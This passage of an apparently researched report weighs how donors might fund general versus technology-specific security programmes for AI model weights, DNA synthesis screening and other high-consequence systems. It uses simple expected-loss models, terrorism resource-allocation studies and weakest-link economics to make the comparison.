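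The evaluators also found that employers still had little demand for cyber policy graduates and that the divide between technical and policy experts remained. University programmes looked likely to continue, but it was unclear whether the think tanks could survive without Hewlett. Some interviewees suspected that Hewlett's large early grants had discouraged other funders, who may have thought their money wasn't needed.

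The evaluation gives a donor good reason to expect that broad grants can create courses, careers and institutions, but little reason to expect fewer break-ins. Hewlett commissioned it, and many of the interviewees had received Hewlett's money or worked for the foundation. The summary reports what they thought had changed, not whether computers became harder to attack.

### Programmes that cover more than one technology

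Founders Pledge, where Ruhl made his suggestion, hasn't announced a cybersecurity programme for high-consequence systems. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* has one portfolio for AI, one for biosecurity, and one for nuclear risk and conflict between major powers. A fourth, "Experimental", can pay for "threat-agnostic detection and response". A cybersecurity project might fit there, but the examples don't include one.

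The closest match among the eleven AI safety funders is the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Its work on "AI resilience" covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the safety of AI models, and it will give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026, according to the bulletin's forecast. This work could include securing both model weights and DNA screening, but the bulletin doesn't mention a shared project to do so. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a smaller fund that gave over $5 million to 11 recipients. The fund invited proposals in biosecurity, cybersecurity and two other AI subjects.

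None of these funders appears to run a single programme to secure AI weights, DNA synthesis, spacecraft, nuclear weapons and industrial plants. But most of them are AI safety charities, so this narrow search could have missed a programme run by a government or a cybersecurity foundation. Governments also pay for general protection under other names. For example, American, British and German agencies have all funded work on seL4.

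The gap may exist partly because large donors divide their staff by field. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Biosecurity Policy* records $16.5 million for RAND, recommended by Open Philanthropy's biosecurity lead. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million, recommended a few months later by the head of Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants. Although both teams supported RAND, neither had an obvious reason to pay for security work in the other's field.

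IST has a similar mix of subjects. It had already incubated the SL5 Task Force when, in September, it opened one centre for cybersecurity and another for technology and strategic stability (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). An organisation like this could probably host a shared project without hiring a whole new staff.

### What a shared programme could look like

A donor could start with a single study or pay for something that several industries would use. Existing projects give a rough idea of the cost, though most served only one field.

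| Form | Existing example | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| Study | RAND's technology and security centre | Gifts of $6 million and $1.02 million to the whole centre |
| Shared component | DARPA's secure aircraft project | $18 million over four and a half years |
| Standard | DNA sequence consortium | $162,500 to $539,800 for one more year |
| Fellowship | RAND's technology policy training | Part of a $5.5 million gift |
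| Red team | Stress tests of DNA suppliers | Unknown |

A cross-domain study could apply the approach RAND used for AI model weights to several technologies and see which defences came up repeatedly. The researchers would need access to specialists in each field, who might cost more than the study's own staff.

A donor who wants to fund a shared component could choose tamper-resistant hardware. In 2026, SFF recommended $598,000 for TamperSec, which works on hardware security for AI. DARPA's $18 million better indicates what it costs to take a new approach through to flight tests.

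A standard is cheaper to write, but somebody has to keep paying to update it, and getting organisations to agree also costs money. The Hewlett Foundation's *Institute for Security and Technology* records $375,000 over two years for IST's Ransomware Task Force, a useful starting point for estimating the cost of a small cross-industry group.

Fellows could spend six months with an AI company and six with a DNA supplier, taking methods from one to the other. Twenty fellows at $150,000 each would cost $3 million a year. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* describes a $5.5 million gift that paid for both RAND's training programme and a research fund, so the training alone cost less than that.

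A red team would try to break into several kinds of system and tell the owners how it had succeeded. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a project, supported by Sentinel Bio, that planned to send DNA suppliers orders from different kinds of customer to see how they responded. A rough estimate of the cost of a red team is about $173,000, which would cover five specialists at $300,000 a year each for six weeks, the time that DARPA's hackers had with Little Bird. Nevo's far more ambitious proposal would have the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command attack important AI systems every three months, using physical break-ins and unknown software flaws. A donor can't buy that, and even a modest private team would need the owners' permission first.

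## General or specific: how to choose where the money goes

With $3 million a year, a donor could pay for twenty fellows who move between AI companies and DNA suppliers, or for ten experienced engineers who work only on protecting AI model weights. The better choice depends on how large each danger is and how much the money would reduce it.

### A simple model

Each dangerous technology, or domain, has an expected loss E_i, which is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the harm it would do. For example, a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that does 1,000 units of harm is an expected loss of 10 units.

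A specific programme cuts the loss in one domain, k, by a fraction s, so it saves s × E_k. A general programme of the same cost would cut losses by a fraction g under the conditions its designers assumed. In domain i it cuts them by g × t_i, where t_i is the transfer rate. General work is the better choice if

g × Σ t_i E_i > s × E_k

where Σ means adding up over all the domains. Normally s is larger than g, because specialists can fit their work to one technology.

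The numbers in this example are invented, as are all the savings figures in this section. The general programme has a g of 10 per cent.

| Domain | Expected loss | Transfer rate | Saved by general work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| B | 3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| C | 1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Total | 14 | | 0.99 |

A specific programme that cuts the loss in domain A by 20 per cent saves 2.0, about twice as much. To save more, general work would need a g above 20 per cent, which means outperforming the specialists in their own domain.

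If six domains each have an expected loss of 10 and a transfer rate of 0.5, the specific programme still saves 2.0, but the general one saves 10 per cent of 30, or 3.0. The case for general work is therefore stronger when risk is spread across many domains than when it is concentrated in a few.

If all the domains are equally dangerous, the size of the loss cancels out, and general work is the better choice when the number of domains multiplied by the transfer rate is greater than s/g. If specific work is twice as effective in its own domain (s/g = 2), general work needs at least three domains at a transfer rate of 0.8, five at 0.5 and eleven at 0.2.

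Technologies that nobody has foreseen count as extra domains. In the first example, general work falls short of specific work by 1.01. If general work's transfer rate to unforeseen technologies were 0.4, the combined expected loss from those technologies would have to be about 25 to close the gap, nearly twice the loss from all three known domains. Some people think most of the danger lies in things nobody has built yet, but a donor who thinks only that surprises are possible should still choose specific work in this example.

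The right comparison for a general programme is the best specific one, which may not be in the most dangerous domain. A programme that cuts a loss of 10 by 4 per cent saves 0.4, while one that cuts a loss of 3 by 20 per cent saves 0.6. In 2002, the University of Maryland economists Gordon and Loeb similarly showed that a company shouldn't necessarily concentrate on its most vulnerable information, because that may be extremely expensive to protect and the money may be better spent on moderately vulnerable information.

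### What terrorism researchers found

Terrorism researchers have studied much the same choice. They compare "target hardening", such as a stronger fence around one site, with "overarching protection", such as border security or intelligence, which covers many sites at once. In *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, Powell (2007) worked out how a government should divide its money between the two, and what it should do if it doesn't know which targets the terrorists prefer.

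Haphuriwat and Bier (2011), in *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection*, note that officials can fairly easily decide which sites to harden, but struggle to compare hardening a site with lowering the chance that someone smuggles a weapon across the border. They applied their model to important sites in Wisconsin, and in some cases its solution was substantially better, by the model's own estimates of damage, than the way officials had actually divided the budget. This result supports doing the calculation but does not prove that it prevents attacks.

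*A Decomposable Resource Allocation Model with Generalized Overarching Protections*, by Yolmeh, Baykal-Gürsoy and Bier, presents a more detailed model. In it, an attacker has to get through every layer of protection around a target, and chooses the target where the expected damage is greatest. When all the targets had equal value, adding more of them to each city shifted money from hardening individual targets to overarching protection, until the shares levelled off. This agrees with the simple model.

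The results were also sensitive to the assumed cost-effectiveness of each kind of protection. When Yolmeh and colleagues lowered one such parameter from 0.1 to 0.075, the best division of the budget changed differently as the number of cities grew. A donor to cybersecurity has much worse estimates, since nobody has measured s, g or the transfer rates for the five technologies. The formula is more useful for calculating how good general work would have to be than for predicting how good it is.

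Their model also allows protection that covers only some of the targets, whereas most earlier ones assumed a single option that covered all of them. A donor could likewise fund a programme that covers only some domains. In the example with six domains, a programme limited to three similar ones might have a g of 15 per cent and a transfer rate of 0.9. It would save 4.05, more than either the fully general programme or the specific one. Spacecraft and industrial plants, the most alike of the five technologies, could belong to such a group.

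### Attackers who change their route

The simple model leaves out how attackers respond to defenses. An attacker who finds one route closed can try another.

Suppose an attacker has four independent ways into a system: a software flaw, a stolen password, a bribed employee and a tampered part. Each has a 5 per cent chance of success. An attacker who tries all four has an 18.5 per cent chance of getting in (1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.185). If a general programme closes the software and password routes, the chance falls to 9.8 per cent, which looks like a reduction of almost half.

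But the attacker now has spare time and money. If they use these to try each remaining route twice, and the attempts are independent, they again have four tries with a 5 per cent chance each, which gives them an 18.5 per cent chance of getting in. An attacker who always planned to use the bribe is also no worse off. The programme has its full effect only against attackers who can't switch routes, perhaps because they can exploit software but have no way to approach an employee.

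This makes general work less attractive for domains that face major states. Software flaws and weak passwords are similar everywhere, so a general programme will tend to close those routes but leave open the ones specific to each technology. A specific programme has a better chance of closing all four routes. The transfer rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the technology, and a measure that transfers well against criminals may transfer badly against an intelligence service.

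However, attackers can also switch targets, which favours a general programme. If a group gives up on stealing an AI model and tries to order dangerous DNA instead, a programme specific to AI loses some of its benefit. A general programme that makes both slightly harder leaves the group with fewer easy alternatives.

The best-studied case of switching is airport security. A meta-analysis by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, described on the US Department of Justice's CrimeSolutions website, found that increases in airport security were followed by about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds, such as bombings and assassinations, in each period studied. Four of the five studies they combined used data from 1968 to 1988, so the result may not apply to modern airports, and it is an even weaker guide to how hackers behave.

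Other criminologists think people exaggerate this effect. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, say that displacement is "far from inevitable" and that prevention often has benefits beyond its intended target. They studied terrorist groups that had attacked aircraft before airports installed metal detectors, and found a complicated mixture of displacement and wider benefits. A donor should therefore ask which attackers could switch targets. A ransomware gang can easily attack a different company, but a cult that wants to stop an asteroid deflection has only one target.

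### Weakest links and best shots

The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, uses a city wall to show three ways security can depend on several people's efforts. In the total effort case, the wall's strength depends on the sum of the builders' work. In the weakest link case, it depends on the wall's lowest point, where attackers climb over. In the best shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest matters. Varian built on earlier work by another economist, Jack Hirshleifer.

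In the weakest-link case, the builder with the least to gain for each unit of cost decides how safe everyone is. The others gain nothing by building higher than the lowest section, so they stop there too.

DNA screening is close to a weakest-link problem. If three suppliers catch 99, 95 and 60 per cent of dangerous orders, a malicious customer who knows this will go to the third and succeed 40 per cent of the time. A grant that improves the best supplier from 99 to 99.9 per cent doesn't change that, but one that improves the worst from 60 to 90 per cent cuts the customer's chance of success to 10 per cent. In Varian's model, the two better suppliers would lower their catch rates to match the worst supplier's 60 per cent. Real suppliers have other reasons to screen well, such as their reputation, but a supplier that is careful only for the sake of public safety has less reason to be if a competitor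 is careless.

Adding participants weakens such a system, since a new one may be weaker than all the rest. It helps in the total-effort case, because one of the participants may be able to do the work more cheaply.

People respond to these differences, at least in the laboratory. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted that people would free-ride least in weakest-link games and most in best-shot games, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. Shirking in a weakest-link game lowers the result for everyone, including the shirker, whereas in a best-shot game people are tempted to wait for somebody else to pay.

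Donors can use this to find general work that others are likely to neglect. The proof of the seL4 kernel is a best-shot good, because one proof is enough and everyone can use it, so each company has a reason to wait for another to fund the next proof. But a verified kernel still has to be installed on each machine, so a donor could fund a proof that everyone needed and still leave the owners with the weakest security as exposed as before.

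Varian's model with an attacker adds a threshold, which depends on each side's ratio of the cost of effort to what it stands to gain. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep them away. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to do everything possible, and the attacker keeps pushing anyway. So a small improvement can help a lot when the attacker is close to giving up, but hardly at all when they are far from it.

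*When is defense in depth unhelpful?* reaches a similar conclusion about states, arguing that no amount of consumer-grade firewalls and antivirus software will stop an attacker who has zero-days, so one highly secure layer is better than many ordinary ones. *Implications of the AI security gap* partly answers this by arguing that a company's level of security matters even if it can't stop the top operations. Both can be right, because raising ten owners from SL1 to SL2 should stop many lone professionals but will hardly hinder a state. If states account for most of the expected loss, the money is better spent on raising one owner above the higher threshold.

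### Predicting future weapons

Ruhl's main argument for general work is that nobody can tell which weapons will matter. This is a good reason to distrust detailed forecasts, but a specific programme can succeed even if its forecast is fairly poor.

Suppose that one of six technologies has an expected loss of 30 and the others have none, but nobody knows which one it is. A donor who picks one at random and cuts its loss by 20 per cent saves 6 if the guess is right, or 1.0 on average. A general programme with a g of 10 per cent and a transfer rate of 0.5 saves 1.5 whichever technology it is, so it is the better choice for a donor who can only guess. Funding a single technology saves more on average if the donor can pick the right one more than one time in four, which is only slightly better than the one-in-six chance of a random guess.

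Ruhl's own examples suggest that broad categories are easier to predict than particular weapons. His Founders Pledge paper lists five kinds of weapon that an advanced civilisation might prefer to asteroids: bioweapons, cyber operations, information weapons, directed-energy weapons and improved nuclear weapons. Most of these build on things that already exist. A shared project would also help more with some than with others. Work on authenticating commands should transfer to a laser in orbit, because somebody could hijack its control system, but a safety controller couldn't stop a campaign of persuasive lies, which needs no machinery that it could shut down.

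A donor can also delay the choice, which is reasonable when owners can add protection later. The case for funding general work is stronger when they can't, as with many spacecraft.

### Scarce specialists

Security experts are hard to hire, and some of what they know is useful almost anywhere. Open Philanthropy began looking in February 2018 for a full-time security specialist to help the organisations it funded. It had not found one when two of its employees, Zabel and Muehlhauser, described the search in a 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

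They gave several reasons. Good candidates had many offers, often to run large teams for six- or seven-figure salaries. The job was varied and didn't match a recognised title, so it would do less for a career than a post at a big technology company. Open Philanthropy was also unusually cautious, because the person would see sensitive information and learn where its grantees were vulnerable. And grantees might feel pressure to work with someone their funder had hired, even if they had doubts about that person.

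Zabel and Muehlhauser expected such people to be useful in both AI and biosecurity. An expert could work out who was likely to attack an organisation, choose defences and check that they worked. Zabel and Muehlhauser thought there was demand for about 3 to 15 such people in 2019, mostly in AI. They considered it more likely than not that demand would exceed 25 within ten years, and plausible that it would exceed 75. Chaver later estimated that the equivalent of 40 to 60 full-time workers were working on AI infrastructure security. That estimate counts existing workers rather than demand, and covers a somewhat different set of jobs, but it suggests that the forecast of more than 25 was about right.

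If experts are scarce, though, having them keep changing fields uses up time that is hard to replace. Someone who needs three months to learn each technology will have 21 productive months in a two-year post that covers one technology, and 12 in a post that covers four. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* argues that small efforts may have increasing returns, so a funder who can pay for only one researcher may do better to keep that person on a single layer of defence.

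The argument is stronger for training than for a shared team, because a person can learn the common skills first and choose a field later, when it is clearer where the need is greatest. Zabel and Muehlhauser suggested learning on a leading security team at a company such as Google, or in an agency such as the NSA or its British counterpart GCHQ. Trainees who never found a job in catastrophic risk would still have a well-paid profession. That makes the path safer for them, but a donor might pay to train people who end up in ordinary commercial security work.

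### Dangerous information

A study of how to attack one technology can help an attacker. Zabel and Muehlhauser give the example of a researcher who describes weaknesses in medical countermeasures in order to fix them, and accidentally reveals them to a hostile reader. General work can often avoid such details. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, a guide for donors, says that its "threat-agnostic" recommendations can be discussed openly without describing particular pathogens. It also includes a checklist for grant-makers that covers dangerous information.

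That works well for better ventilation or protective masks, which help against many diseases. It works less well for cybersecurity, because a flaw in a shared component endangers everyone who uses it. The leaked PHP attack put far more machines at risk than a leaked flaw in one plant's custom software would have.

A general red team would also hold many clients' secrets in one place. If it had tested the defences of an AI company, a DNA supplier and a nuclear laboratory, its files would be a better target than any one client's. The team could keep each client's findings on a separate network and let only a few people see all of them, but then its staff would have trouble spotting the common problems that justified sharing a team. General training, standards and proofs don't have this difficulty.

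### Advice that nobody follows

Much general security advice is sound, well known and ignored. For example, no new research was needed to show that the default passwords in Poland were dangerous. The transfer rate describes only what a measure does once applied, so a fair comparison also has to include the share of owners who apply it.

In the example with six equal domains, general work saves 3.0 if everyone adopts it and 0.9 if 30 per cent do. A specific programme can also suffer from low adoption, but its staff can visit a handful of owners and help them adopt the work. If 90 per cent of owners adopt the specific work, it saves 1.8, and general work needs 60 per cent adoption to match that.

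One answer is to build the protection into products. If a controller won't run until someone sets a new password, the plant that buys it doesn't need a campaign about default passwords. A general programme then only has to persuade the manufacturers, who are fewer than their customers, though this doesn't change old equipment.

The law can also help, and Varian's analysis suggests which rule to use. In a total-effort case, it is enough to hold liable the party who could have prevented the failure most cheaply. This doesn't work in general in a weakest-link case, because safety needs effort from everybody. A court or regulator should then set a standard of due care and make anyone who falls short of it pay for the harm. With a standard in place, each owner also knows what to expect of the others and has less reason to settle for the lowest level of effort.

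A donor who wants general standards in a weakest-link field should therefore set aside money to get them into law, contracts or insurance. The new US rule on DNA screening uses research funding in a similar way, since suppliers that fall short lose their federally funded customers.

### What industry would pay for anyway

A donation achieves nothing extra if it pays for something the owner would have bought anyway. In the first example, the specific programme in domain A saves 2.0 and the general one saves 0.99. If companies in domain A would have done 60 per cent of the specific work without the donation, the donor's contribution falls to 0.8, and the general programme is better, provided that nobody else would have funded it. This is an important objection to spending charitable money on protecting AI weights, which belong to some of the richest companies in the world.

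But general work also has rich sponsors. Governments paid for much of seL4, and AI companies are already scanning open-source software. If others would have done 30 per cent of the general work anyway, it saves only 0.69. The specific programme is then ahead again, unless companies would have done about two-thirds of the specific work anyway.

Owners probably won't buy enough security by themselves. Gordon and Loeb concluded that a company seeking the best return should spend only a small fraction of the loss it expects from a breach. Nevo pointed out that the company also doesn't count other people's losses.

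To see how much difference this makes, suppose a company has a 20 per cent chance of losing its model weights. Spending $10 million halves the chance, $20 million cuts it to a third, $30 million to a quarter, and so on. The table shows how much the company should spend to minimise its security costs plus the losses it counts.

| Losses the company counts | Best spending | Remaining chance of theft |
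|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $22 million | 6.3% |
| $1 billion | $35 million | 4.5% |
| $10 billion | $131 million | 1.4% |

If the harm is split as in the earlier example, with $1 billion falling on the company and $9 billion on everyone else, the company would choose the middle row, although the bottom row would be best for society. The top row could apply if the theft had an even chance of staying secret and would cost the company nothing unless it became public. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, raises this possibility in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, pointing out that a hidden breach could harm users and national security without hurting the company's finances or reputation.

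RAND also expected a gap, writing in 2024 that if AI became much more capable within a few years, enough security would require investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be". Donors should not fund the first $35 million of protection in the table, which the company will buy for itself. They should look for ways to make the next $96 million of protection cheaper rather than pay for all of it. Brundage suggests collective investment in research and development for this purpose, which would be general across AI companies but not across technologies.

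### Secrecy, scrutiny and races

All the calculations so far assume that better security is good. That assumption is fairly safe for a chemical plant's safety controller, but people who worry about AI disagree about whether it always holds for model weights.

Security may reduce outside scrutiny. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that secrecy would increase the risks of losing control of AGI and of a few people gaining too much power. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as good as the best humans at every mental task.) Brundage adds that fewer people can examine the work if a company divides up its knowledge. *Implications of the AI security gap* predicts that security strong enough to stop a state would greatly slow safety research, along with everything else.

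Security could also speed up a race between countries, as *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* explains. If a rival can quickly steal the winner's model, winning isn't worth much and losing isn't so bad. For example, a country might gain 100 from being the only one with the model, while its rival loses 100. If the rival can soon steal a copy, the gain and the loss might be only 20 each. Good security would then raise the difference between winning and losing from 40 to 200, giving both countries more reason to hurry. The essay presents this as one plausible effect and doesn't claim that weight security does more harm than good.

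People who favour stronger security think it is more likely to calm a race. A careful company that can't keep its work secret has little to gain from a lead, since a less careful rival can take the results. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes a model in which a large lead is good for safety because the leader has time to work on it. Spies shrink the lead and make the competitors more hostile to each other. A developer that is twelve months ahead can spend six on testing and still finish first, but not if a theft cuts its lead to one month. However, secrecy, the obvious defence against spies, also has disadvantages, according to the essay.

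The two arguments concern different stages of the race. The prospect of a secure prize may make countries race harder from the beginning, while a secure lead lets the leader slow down near the end. It's unclear which effect is larger, and the answer could depend on whether the leader would use the extra time for safety.

A company can reduce the conflict between security and scrutiny by letting outside inspectors examine the model inside the secure building. It can also publish the results of safety tests without revealing the weights. Secrecy about research methods is harder to reconcile with scrutiny, because outsiders may need to know the methods to judge the work.

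Even if these concerns are correct, they don't automatically favour general work. The better response to doubts about one technology is usually to leave it out. Suppose domain A in the first example is AI, and the harm from racing cancels 70 per cent of the benefit of protecting it. The specific programme then saves 0.6 instead of 2.0, but the general programme also protects AI, so its total falls from 0.99 to 0.43. The donor could save the same 0.6 by funding a specific programme in domain B instead (20 per cent of 3).

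### When to fund one, the other or both

Specific work is better when one danger is much larger than the others, when a capable attacker can switch routes, or when the protection depends on knowledge of the technology. It also suits a field with few owners, since a small team can work with each of them. The donor still has to find something the owners wouldn't have bought for themselves.

General work is better when several technologies are about equally dangerous, transfer rates are high and the owners will use the result. It has a further advantage when the product is a best-shot good that everyone is waiting for someone else to fund. It also suits a donor who believes that much of the danger lies in unforeseen technologies, but only in forms likely to fit those technologies, such as training and methods of analysis.

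Cost alone can settle whether to fund general or specific protection. Hausken, Bier and Zhuang (2009), in *Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards*, studied a defender who can buy protection against terrorism, protection against natural disasters, or "all-hazards" protection against both. When all-hazards protection is cheap enough, the defender should buy only that. As it becomes more expensive, the defender should add whichever single-purpose protection is more cost-effective. Once it costs more than the two separate kinds together, the defender shouldn't buy any of it. By the same reasoning, if a tamper-resistant part for AI chips costs $5 million to develop and one for DNA machines costs $4 million, a shared design that costs $12 million is a poor buy, because developing the two parts separately would cost only $9 million.

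Funding both general and specific programmes makes sense when the first money spent on each does the most good. Suppose a donor in the first example can afford two programmes. The first specific programme in domain A saves 2.0, but a second would save only another 0.5 because the easy improvements are gone. Adding a general programme instead saves about 0.83, less than the 0.99 it would save alone, because the specific programme has already reduced the loss in domain A. One of each saves about 2.83, compared with 2.5 for two specific programmes.

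A donor may also do better by first paying for a study of the transfer rate. Say that specific work would save 2.0, and general work would save either 1.0 or 4.0, with equal chances. Without more information, the donor should choose general work, which saves 2.5 on average. If a study showed which figure was right, the donor could choose specific work when general work would save only 1.0, and general work when it would save 4.0, for an average of 3.0. If the study took 5 per cent of the budget and the savings fell in proportion, the average would still be 2.85. The study is useful only if the donor is willing to drop the general programme when the result is bad.
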